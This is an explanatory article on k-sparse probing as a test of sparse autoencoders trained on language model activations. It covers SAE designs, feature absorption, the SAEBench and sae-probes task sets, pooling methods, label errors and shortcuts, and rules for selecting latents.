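# K-sparse probing as a test of sparse autoencoders

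## What a k-sparse probe says about a sparse autoencoder

K-sparse probing tests whether a network represents a human concept in a small number of its units. Researchers now use it mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned directions out of many thousands. A researcher takes texts labelled for some concept (French or not, nurse or not), runs them through the language model and then the SAE, picks the k SAE units that best track the label (often just one), and trains a simple classifier on only those units. The score is how well the classifier does on new texts. People use this score mostly to compare SAEs, and it is one of the metrics in SAEBench, a public suite that Chanin (2026) describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

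### From activations to latents

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. This sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open model used for most of the SAEBench results, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

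Taken one at a time, those numbers mean little, for two reasons. First, models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They can do this if the directions for different concepts overlap slightly and only a few concepts are present at once. Second, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out, nothing in the residual stream ties a concept to a single coordinate. "French" may well have a direction in the 2,304-dimensional space, but there is no reason for it to line up with, say, coordinate 517.

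An SAE is an attempt to find such directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. In its basic form it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry $h_i$ of the resulting vector is a latent, and its value is how strongly that latent fires on this token. The decoder then approximates the original activation as $\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_i h_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_D$. The sum weights each learned direction $d_i$ by its latent's value, so only active latents contribute. Together, these directions form the dictionary.

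Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, so it discourages using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. This loss is the only training signal, and it is computed without labels, using only activations from a large amount of ordinary text.

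Width and L0 describe an SAE for most purposes. Width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for their benchmark, *SAEBench*, with widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, and aimed for L0 values from 20 to 640. At a width of 65k and an L0 of 40, about one latent in 1,600 is active on a typical token.

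### What the probe tests

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's internal activations to predict a labelled property of the input. The usual choice is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes it into a probability. A dense probe gives a weight to every coordinate of the activation. A k-sparse probe on an SAE uses only a set $I$ of k latents:

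$$P(\text{concept present}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i h_i\Big), \qquad |I| = k$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function. When k is 1 there is hardly any classifier left. The probe has one weight and one bias, which amounts to a cut-off on the activation of a single latent.

The metric relies on the probe being too simple to construct a concept itself. The labels are used only after the SAE is trained, to choose the latents and fit a few parameters. A threshold on one latent cannot combine pieces of "French" that are spread across many latents. If it separates French text from other text, that latent already fired on French, or on something that correlates with French in that dataset, and mostly not on other text. Because the SAE was trained without language labels, Karvonen and colleagues take high accuracy as a sign that it isolated the concept on its own.

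A k-sparse probe on latents tests whether the dictionary has concentrated the concept in a few of them. A dense probe tests only whether the concept is linearly readable at all, that is, whether any weighted sum of the 2,304 coordinates separates the positive texts from the negative ones. It can therefore succeed even when the concept is spread across all the coordinates.

Comparing a dense probe on the activation $x$ with a one-latent probe helps show whether a failure comes from the SAE or the language model. The encoder computes every latent from $x$, so an SAE can rearrange or lose information but cannot add any. If the dense probe fails on a concept, a failure of the latents is weak evidence against the SAE, because the language model may not represent the concept. If the dense probe succeeds and the one-latent probe fails, the information was in $x$ and the SAE either spread it across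 several latents or lost it. Neither probe shows that the language model uses the concept to predict the next token. Testing that requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

One latent per concept may also not be the right target. SAEBench runs the test with k at 1, 2 and 5 but concentrates on 1, because a person reading the dictionary would like each concept to have a single latent. But SAEBench also cites evidence that models spread some concepts over several latents, and for someone studying how the model organises concepts, one that needs five latents is not necessarily a failure.

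### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A one-latent probe can do badly even when the SAE has, in some sense, learned the concept. A milder cause is feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower latents, typically as the SAE gets wider. Later papers trace this observation to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of SAEs on a one-layer transformer. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from its search for latents that detect the first letter of a token. In one SAE of width 16k, one latent fired on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

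When a concept is split between two latents, a probe on either one misses the cases the other covers, and a probe on both does much better. Chanin and colleagues therefore treat a clear jump in the probe's performance from k to k + 1 latents as a sign that the added latent holds another piece of a split concept. They do not think this kind of splitting is much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and understand.

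Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. The same study found a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens, but not on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" fired on it, and that latent's decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did, so it was carrying the first-letter information in place of the general latent.

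The loss function rewards this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Two separate latents reproduce it with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along the diagonal between the two directions reproduces it equally well with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single latent, which leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short".

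Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four artificial concepts and an SAE of four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. Raising k helps less with these missed cases than with a concept split evenly across latents, because adding the "short" latent to a probe recovers only that one word.

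### Seven ways to make an autoencoder sparse

SAEBench compares seven kinds of SAE, which differ mostly in how training enforces sparsity. The ReLU SAE is the original design, given by the formulas above. Its L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so latents fire too weakly, an effect known as shrinkage. For example, if a single latent's correct value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss at activation $h$ is $(1-h)^2 + h$. This is lowest at $h = 1/2$, so the latent fires at half strength.

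Three of the other designs keep a penalty and try to fix its problems. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduces the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into a part that determines which latents fire and a part that determines how strongly, and penalises only the first. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises L0 directly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) introduces p-annealing, a training method that starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it to $\sum_i h_i^p$ by lowering p from 1 to 0.2, which brings it closer to a count of active latents.

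Two more do without a sparsity penalty. The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced for language models, keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes all others. BatchTopK, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same rule to a whole batch of n tokens at once, keeping the n × k largest activations, so that some tokens get more latents than others. (The k in these names is the number of latents the SAE may activate. It has nothing to do with the k of a k-sparse probe, and an SAE with k = 40 can perfectly well face a probe with k = 1.)

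The seventh design, the Matryoshka SAE, is meant to reduce splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that orders its latents and trains nested dictionaries together. A short initial stretch of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, as must a longer stretch that includes the first, and so on up to the full width. The early latents have to cover the general case because their reconstruction can't use a specialised "short" latent further down the list. Bussmann and colleagues report a small loss in reconstruction in exchange. The SAEBench version uses the BatchTopK rule and is called Matryoshka BatchTopK.

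### Why researchers wanted a labelled test

The main argument for most new SAE designs has been lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity (L0). Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE does perfectly on both measures but is useless. It is infinitely wide, with a latent for every possible activation, and activates exactly one latent per token, so its latents are just a numbered list of activations. Absorption is a more ordinary example of the same problem. Sparsity improves and reconstruction holds steady, but a latent that looked like a clean letter detector becomes unreliable.

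Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a model to compare the dictionary with. To approximate one, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where one can write down properties such as "there is a knight on f3" and check every position for them. For each property, their coverage metric takes the single latent that classifies it best, then averages the results across properties. This is essentially a one-latent test with labels, but it depends on the rules of a board game. Ordinary language has no equivalent rules, though there are datasets in which people have labelled some concepts.

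K-sparse probing predates its use on SAEs. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to individual neurons to study how many neurons represent a concept, using over 100 labelled features and seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found concepts represented by combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, while some middle-layer neurons appeared to be dedicated to one concept, such as Python code.

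Gao and colleagues applied the idea to SAE latents the following year. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they trained a separate one-input probe on every latent and kept the best result. They liked that the test takes little compute, but acknowledged that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE gets no credit for making sensible distinctions in text if nobody has made a dataset for them.

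*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), then turned the idea into a fixed procedure that anyone can run on their own SAE. The beta version came out on 10 December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, and the paper appeared at ICML that year.

The second version of the test comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 labelled tasks. They wanted to find out whether SAE latents help a practitioner who simply wants a good classifier, not to rank dictionaries. Their code later became a package, the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, that scores any compatible SAE on those tasks. According to Chanin, it joined SAEBench after the suite's publication. The current *SAE Bench* software lists both versions, as "Sparse Probing" and "Sparse Probing (SAE Probes version)". They use different tasks and fit the classifier differently, so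 a sparse probing score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

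## Choosing labelled concepts and encoding the texts

A k-sparse probe can test only concepts that have labelled texts, so the procedure starts with choosing datasets. Researchers have mainly used three collections of datasets to probe SAEs. All three adapt public datasets built for other purposes, including sets of product reviews, news articles and exam questions, by turning their labels into yes-or-no tasks.

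| Collection | Tasks | What the labels cover | Longest text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61 | Languages, news topics, occupations, two-word phrases, exam answers, ethical judgements | 64 tokens | Cross-entropy |
| Karvonen and colleagues (SAEBench) | 35 | Professions, product categories, sentiment, languages, programming languages, news topics | 128 tokens | Accuracy |
| Kantamneni and colleagues (sae-probes) | 113 | Most of the above plus places, headlines, grammar, logic, spam, medical topics and more | 1,024 tokens | AUC |

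### What is in the three collections

Gao and colleagues chose a varied set of tasks to check for features they expected a good SAE to find. Some tasks concern the surface of a text, such as the language of a European Parliament speech or whether a string is base64 (binary data written as letters and digits). In others, the label is whether an answer to a science question is correct. They took the occupation tasks and the phrase tasks ("blood pressure", "living room") from earlier work on neurons by Gurnee and colleagues.

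SAEBench covers a narrower range, with 35 tasks from five datasets: Bias in Bios (short biographies, labelled by profession), Amazon Reviews (labelled by product category and sentiment), Europarl (the parliamentary speeches again, labelled by language), GitHub (code, labelled by programming language) and AG News (articles, labelled by topic). Each task is one-versus-all, with texts in the chosen class as positives and all others as negatives. Karvonen and colleagues draw the classes in subsets of at most five, sometimes several from one dataset, to keep the share of positives at 0.2 or more, since ten classes of equal size would reduce it to 0.1.

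The subsets also affect what a task measures. The "nurse" task in SAEBench involves distinguishing nurses from up to four other professions, rather than from all other subjects. If none of those professions is medical, a general latent for medicine could score as well as a latent for nurses. A latent can also score well by detecting the negative class. On the task of classifying whether a historical figure is male, the best single latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found activates on references to women. It reaches an AUC of 0.892 because a text that doesn't activate it is probably about a man.

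Kantamneni and colleagues chose 113 tasks that range from very easy to nearly impossible. They deliberately included some that they expected to be hard, such as telling front-page headlines from the rest. A dense probe on the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B (a larger version of the model in SAEBench) has an AUC of 1.000 on whether a text contains "living room" and on whether code is in C. Its AUC is 0.995 on whether an athlete plays basketball, given only the name (Jimmy Butler does, Steve Balboni doesn't). The AUC drops to 0.750 on whether a historical figure was a politician, 0.695 on whether a commonsense claim is true, and 0.618 on whether a medical text concerns the digestive system.

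Hard tasks suit a study of practical classifiers but are less useful for comparing dictionaries. When even the dense probe scores only 0.618, a latent's poor score is weak evidence against the SAE. Tasks that the dense probe gets perfectly right are better for this comparison.

Of the two newer collections, the one from Kantamneni and colleagues has 113 yes-or-no tasks and the one from Karvonen and colleagues has 35. The difference can look bigger than it is because Kantamneni and colleagues call each task a dataset, while Karvonen and colleagues count five datasets across their 35 tasks. The 113 tasks come from 27 cited sources, which is still a good deal more variety than five, but they are not 113 independent concepts. Twenty-one of them ask about a two-word phrase, so phrase detection makes up almost a fifth of the score in a plain average.

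Only seven of the 113 tasks come from SAEBench (one on Amazon reviews, three on code and three on AG News), and language identification, an obvious concept for a single latent to represent, is missing. An SAE could therefore do well on one collection and worse on the other without the results contradicting each other. Averaging over more tasks should also give a steadier score, and Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable metric in his audit of SAEBench.

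### How many texts, and how much of each

SAEBench samples 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for every task, mainly to keep the amount of computation the same across tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues train on 1,024 texts in their standard setting, or on as many as a smaller dataset allows. Their test sets average 1,945 texts, but some have as few as 100. The result for a single task is less precise when its test set is small. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from sampling test texts is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 texts and 3 points with 100.

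Both collections truncate long texts. SAEBench stops at 128 tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues allow 1,024 tokens and cut any excess from the beginning, which keeps the end of the text, the part their probes use.

For code, SAEBench also drops the first 150 characters, roughly 50 tokens, because source files often open with a licence notice. A probe might learn to recognise the notice, or the comment marks around it, instead of the programming language. Karvonen and colleagues adopted this step from Gurnee and colleagues and call it crude. Many licence notices are longer than 150 characters, so some licence text surely remains.

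### From a text to a list of latent values

The encoding turns each text into one number per latent. For an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it goes like this:

1. Split the text into tokens, cut it to the maximum length, and run the language model on it.
2. Save the layer-12 activation of every token. A text of 100 tokens gives 100 vectors of 2,304 numbers.
3. Mask the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or pad it to a fixed length.
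4. Run the SAE's encoder on each remaining token separately. With a width of 16k, each token now has about 16,000 latent values, nearly all of them zero.
5. Pool over the tokens, which leaves a single list of about 16,000 values for the whole text.

The first three steps do not involve the SAE, so a researcher can do them once and reuse the saved activations for every SAE on that layer, which keeps the test fast. The *SAE Bench* documentation lists 15 minutes of set-up and 3 minutes per SAE for the original version, on a single consumer graphics card with SAEs of width 16k. The sae-probes version takes 25 minutes of set-up and 5 minutes per SAE.

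Leaving special tokens unmasked could spoil the result. SAEBench masks them because some SAEs were not trained on them, including those in Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The first position in a text is also unusual. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, its activation is more than ten times as large as at other positions, except in the earliest and last layers.

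Suppose a latent fires at 100 on the beginning-of-text marker. Nothing comes before the marker, so the latent's activation there is the same in every text. If the pooling step takes the maximum, every text gets a value of at least 100 for this latent, and any lower activations on real words are lost. If the pooling step takes the mean, the marker adds 100 divided by the number of tokens. This raises the values of short texts more than those of long ones, so the probe can use the latent to predict text length even if the latent has nothing to do with length.

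### Mean, maximum or last token

Write $h_{t,i}$ for the value of latent $i$ on token $t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens left after masking. The three usual ways of pooling are

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i} \qquad\quad \text{maximum: } \max_{t}\, h_{t,i} \qquad\quad \text{last token: } h_{T,i}$$

Each one amounts to a guess about where in the text the concept shows up.

The mean suits concepts that run through the whole text. If a latent for French fires at 3 on 90 of the 100 tokens in a speech, its mean is 2.7, and a few missed tokens hardly change it. The mean works poorly for brief mentions. If a latent for nurses fires at 10 on one of 100 tokens, its mean is 0.1, the same as if it had fired at 0.5 on 20 unrelated tokens.

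The maximum keeps the 10 and separates those two texts easily. This method relies on the concept showing clearly at least once, and it is sensitive to stray activations. If a latent misfires independently on 1% of tokens, it will misfire at least once in 72% of 128-token texts.

Last-token pooling represents a text by the activation on its last token. In these language models, the activation on each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire text. Kantamneni and colleagues chose this method for that reason, and because most probing studies use it. The method assumes that the model carries the concept forward to the last token. It may not, since the model also has to use that activation to predict the next token.

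The same authors tried all three on latents, with 128 latents per probe and an SAE with an L0 of 68. For headlines about Iran, the last token gave an AUC of 0.892, the mean 0.995 and the maximum 0.997. One telling word anywhere in the headline is enough, and it need not be at the end. For questions about everyday physics, where the probe has to tell good answers from bad ones, the last token did best, at 0.836, against 0.760 for the maximum and 0.657 for the mean. No single word gives the answer away there. Over the 46 tasks whose scores they list, the maximum beat the mean on 39 and lost on two, and the averages come to 0.92 for the maximum, 0.91 for the last token and 0.88 for the mean. (Pooling helps the SAE side of a comparison, though a dense probe that learns which tokens to read takes back most of the gain.)

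SAEBench uses the mean because Karvonen and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum and found the mean slightly more accurate. The 46 tasks suggest the opposite, most likely because the two studies chose different tasks. SAEBench's tasks cover language, programming language, topic and product category, which are properties of a whole text, so an average over the whole text suits them well. The set-ups also differ in other ways, including the number of latents, the length of the texts and the score, so neither result shows which pooling is best in general.

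Higher accuracy is also a slightly odd reason to prefer mean pooling in a test of dictionaries, because averaging can hide the faults that the test is meant to find. If the French latent failed to fire on ten more tokens because narrower latents had absorbed those cases, its mean would fall from 2.7 to 2.4 and the probe would still classify the speech correctly. With last-token pooling, the same gap would cause an error whenever a text ended on one of those tokens. A dictionary can therefore get a high SAEBench score even if the latent being probed misses a fair number of tokens.

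The documentation of the packaged *SAE Probes Benchmark* does not specify a pooling method. The package reuses code from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose standard probes use the last token, so it presumably does too. If so, the two sparse probing scores in SAEBench differ in both the token positions they use and the concepts they test.

### Wrong labels and shortcuts

A probe's score measures agreement with the labels, which are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found this in CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent in one of their widest SAEs, with about a million latents, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and reached an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

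They then had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the CoLA label for 25% of the sentences. If the vote were always right, a latent that tracked grammar perfectly would score only 75% on the original labels, and a researcher might dismiss it as mediocre.

But the language models' vote is sometimes wrong. Both the latent and the language models reject "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is good English, if a little literary. In CoLA's own earlier check, a vote of native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of labels in dispute than as an error rate.

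Kantamneni and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the majority vote on the disputed sentences. The single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents, with a dense probe well behind. But this test favours whichever classifier learned the original labels least well. A probe that copied those labels exactly would get every disputed sentence wrong, while a coin flip would get half of them right. On the full set of sentences, the three classifiers agreed with the vote about equally often, so the latent must have done worse than the others on the undisputed sentences.

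Even when the labels are correct, a probe can predict them from something irrelevant. One of the 113 tasks is to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single latent that fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation gets an AUC of 0.82 on this task. In a check of each text's last token, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. Someone who saw only the score could easily conclude that the SAE had a latent for machine-written prose.

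Last-token pooling makes this case worse because the probe uses the activation at the token where the two classes differ. In a mean over 200 tokens, the final full stop would have a weight of only 1/200. The shortcut is not specific to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues' dense probe for this task also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

They found these cases by taking the best single latent for each task and having GPT-4o describe what it fires on. For headlines from the years of the Obama administration, the best latent has an AUC of 0.782 and the description "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". That has no obvious connection to Obama, so the latent probably picks up a quirk of the dataset. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the full stops because it relies on an automatic description, which can be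 wrong. The best latent for places in Italy has an AUC of 0.989 and supposedly fires on the names of researchers.

Whether a latent tracks a shortcut is sometimes debatable. In another task, which is to identify reading-comprehension questions about causes, a latent for questions that begin with "Why?" scores 0.947. Kantamneni and colleagues list this latent as potentially spurious. One could equally argue that asking about causes mostly means asking why, so the latent represents a reasonable version of the concept.

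Three AG News topics are a clearer case, and more of a problem for SAEBench because it uses the same dataset. A single latent separates each of these topics from the others with an AUC of about 0.99. The latent's description mentions mathematical and programming notation, and it also scores 1.000 on a task where the label is whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it classifies the news articles by length. SAEBench cuts its texts at 128 tokens and averages over those tokens, which may weaken or remove this shortcut. Comparing the lengths of the positive and negative texts before fitting any probe would be an easy way to check.

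## Picking the k latents and training the classifier

After pooling, each text is a row of about 16,000 numbers, one per latent. The remaining steps are to pick k of those columns and fit a classifier to them. The usual rule for picking latents is very simple, and a small change to it can raise or lower the same SAE's score.

### The procedure for one task

Write $h_{j,i}$ for the pooled value of latent $i$ on text $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ for the training texts with and without the concept. The mean difference of latent $i$ is

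$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} h_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} h_{j,i}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues rank the latents by $|\Delta_i|$ and keep the top k. Because they use the absolute value, the top k can include latents that fire mostly on the negative texts, such as the one for references to women in the task about male historical figures. Ranking by the signed difference would put that latent near the bottom.

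The next step is a logistic regression on the k selected columns. With the Python libraries NumPy and scikit-learn, a basic version of the whole procedure for one task takes a few lines:

```python
def k_sparse_score(H_train, y_train, H_test, y_test, k):
    diff = H_train[y_train == 1].mean(0) - H_train[y_train == 0].mean(0)
    top = np.argsort(-np.abs(diff))[:k]
    probe = LogisticRegression().fit(H_train[:, top], y_train)
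    return probe.score(H_test[:, top], y_test)
```

Only the training texts are used to choose the latents and fit the weights, because with so many latents, some will match the training labels by chance. Suppose 16,384 latents each fire on a random half of the texts, with no relation to the label. With eight training texts, a given latent has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight labels, so about 64 latents would match them all. On new texts, those latents would be right half the time. With thousands of training texts, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible, but weaker chance matches still happen, and scoring on new texts keeps them from inflating the result.

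To get a single score for an SAE, a researcher repeats the selection and training for every task and averages the results. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package saves a separate results file for each task, so a user can also see which concepts raised or lowered the average.

### Eight texts and three latents

An invented example shows how the choice of latents affects the score. Four texts are in French and four are not, and the SAE has three latents:

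| Latent | French texts | Other texts | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 1.45 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 9, 7, 8, 8 | 6, 9, 4, 9 | 1.00 |

A is a decent latent for French, but it misses the fourth French text. B fires only on that text. Absorption looks like this in a probe's inputs, with a narrow latent firing where the general latent should have fired. C fires strongly on every text and slightly more on French.

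With k at 1, the rule picks A. A cut-off at 1 classifies 7 of the 8 texts correctly. It misses the fourth French text because A is 0 there, as it is on three of the non-French texts. The 0.2 on the other non-French text does no harm because it falls below the cut-off. Chanin makes the same point about real SAEs, where the probe learns its own threshold for each latent and so doesn't penalise a latent for firing more than it should. This holds only when the false activations are weaker than the true ones. A missing activation is worse for the score because no threshold can separate that text from the ones where the latent is correctly 0.

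When k is 2, the selection rule adds C, which has the second-largest mean difference, but the best score is still 7 of 8. Among the texts where A is 0, the French one has a C value of 8, and two of the others have 6 and 9. A linear classifier that rejects both 6 and 9 must also reject everything between them, including the French text.

Dividing each latent's values by their standard deviation over the eight texts (0.96 for A, 0.99 for B and 1.66 for C) changes the mean differences to 1.52, 0.76 and 0.60, so B moves into second place. The rule "A + B is greater than 1" then classifies all eight texts correctly. At k = 2, the same SAE therefore scores 87.5% without rescaling and 100% with it. Rescaling makes no difference at the other values of k in this example, because both versions pick A at k = 1 and use all three latents at k = 3.

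With the best possible cut-off, C alone gets 6 texts right and B alone gets 5, so ranking latents by their separate accuracy would have picked C too. B is worth adding only because of what A misses.

### What the mean difference measures

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the latents unscaled. The decoder adds up each latent's value times its direction $d_i$, so with mean or last-token pooling the average reconstruction of the positive texts differs from that of the negative texts by exactly

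$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i$$

If every direction has length 1, $|\Delta_i|$ is the size of latent $i$'s contribution to this difference. In the example, C contributes more than B, but a latent with a large contribution may not reliably separate the two classes. C ranges from 4 to 9 on the non-French texts alone, so a gap of 1 between its averages is little help in telling whether a single text is French.

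The argument also depends on the decoder directions having equal length. In a ReLU SAE, halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder direction leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Rescaling C this way lowers its mean difference to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the unscaled rule now picks B and the score rises to 8 of 8. Karvonen and colleagues describe the standard design as keeping the decoder directions normalised, which rules out this rescaling. The normalisation is still worth checking when comparing SAEs from different codebases.

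Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on units. It gives the same order as ranking latents by the absolute correlation between their values and the label. It also gives the same order as the ANOVA F-score, a standard statistic that compares the gap between groups with the spread inside them:

$$F_i = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1 + n_0} \cdot \frac{\Delta_i^2}{s_i^2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts, and $s_i^2$ is the variance within the two classes. The values are 8.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C. The LessWrong post *making linear probes interpretable* selects SAE latents this way, keeping the 2,000 with the highest F-scores. It then fits an elastic net, a regression with both L1 and L2 penalties.

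Scaling does carry a risk, since B is selected because of one text, which could easily be luck in a set of eight. SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts per task, so a latent that fired on only one of them would have a very low correlation with the label and would not be selected.

Another way to remove the effect of scale is to replace each value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1, C becomes 1 on all eight texts, its mean difference drops to zero, and the rule picks A and B. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that this binarization improves SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tried it with the same threshold on max-pooled latents and got worse results than without it. Presumably the strength of an activation usually carries some information that binarization discards.

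The SAEBench paper does not make clear how the benchmark handles sign and scale when selecting latents. Karvonen and colleagues write that they select by "maximum mean difference", comparing mean activations on positive and negative texts. The difference could be signed or absolute, and the description doesn't mention scaling. For scores comparable with published ones, running the package is safer than rebuilding this step from the paper.

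In practice, ranking by mean difference selects some odd latents. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues list the eight latents with the largest differences in an SAE of width 131k, which are the ones a probe with k = 8 would use. One of them fires on mentions of living rooms and has an AUC of 1.0 on validation texts. The other seven are of doubtful value, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.92. The one with an AUC of 0.92 has an automatic description about computer systems and engineering, and another supposedly responds to numbers and dates.

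### Other ways to choose

SAEBench took the mean-difference rule from Gurnee and colleagues, who had compared it with more elaborate methods for choosing neurons. One of these, adaptive thresholding, starts with a classifier on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats until k are left. Another uses an optimisation algorithm to choose the k neurons, and for small k the chosen set can be proved to be the best. Both methods evaluate neurons together, so in principle they can find a pair like A and B. Karvonen and colleagues chose the mean difference because it is simple and fast, and because Gurnee and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the more complicated methods.

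Part of the reason may be that the mean difference is closely related to L1-penalised logistic regression. Imagine fitting such a regression to all the latents at once, starting with a penalty so large that every weight is zero, and then slowly reducing it. A latent's weight can leave zero only when the pull of the data on it exceeds the penalty. At the start, with $n$ texts of which a share $p$ are positive, that pull is

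$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,|\Delta_i|$$

The first latent to get a nonzero weight is therefore the one with the largest absolute mean difference, so the two methods pick the same latent when k = 1.

L1 regression and the mean difference can select different latents from the second one on. In the example, A gets a nonzero weight once the penalty falls below 2.9. As A's weight grows, the remaining error concentrates on the fourth French text, and B gets a nonzero weight at a penalty of about 1.8, while C's weight is still zero. L1 regression finds the right pair without any rescaling because it takes into account what A already covers, which the mean difference does not.

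Gao and colleagues avoid ranking altogether, since they probe every latent separately. They keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or 0. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, minimizing the loss would give the worst fit.) Cross-entropy is lower when the probe gives more probability to the correct labels. A probe that always predicts 50% scores 0.693, and one that gives every correct label 100% scores 0. Each probe has only two parameters, so they fit it with the Newton-Raphson method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to get close to the minimum in a few steps.

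Fitting a separate classifier to each latent is the most direct way to test whether any single latent tracks the concept. Choosing one latent by mean difference gives only a lower bound on the best latent's score, up to sampling noise. But testing every latent requires many more fits. Across 61 tasks, an SAE with 16,384 latents needs about a million, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, would need about a billion.

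The $z_i$ in the formula is the latent's pre-activation, its value before the SAE sets all but the largest values to zero. Using pre-activations makes the test more lenient about gaps in a latent's firing. Latent A is 0 on the fourth French text and on three non-French ones, but its pre-activation might have been −0.1 on the French text and −2 on the others. A probe could use that difference, but the decoder receives only the values after zeroing. An SAE can therefore get credit for a distinction that is missing from the values it decodes.

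A compromise is to shortlist latents by mean difference. To find the best single latent for each task, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top 128 by mean difference, fitted a one-latent probe to each, and kept the latent whose probe did best. This takes 128 fits per task instead of thousands, and it avoids choosing a latent with large but unreliable activations just because it ranks first by mean difference.

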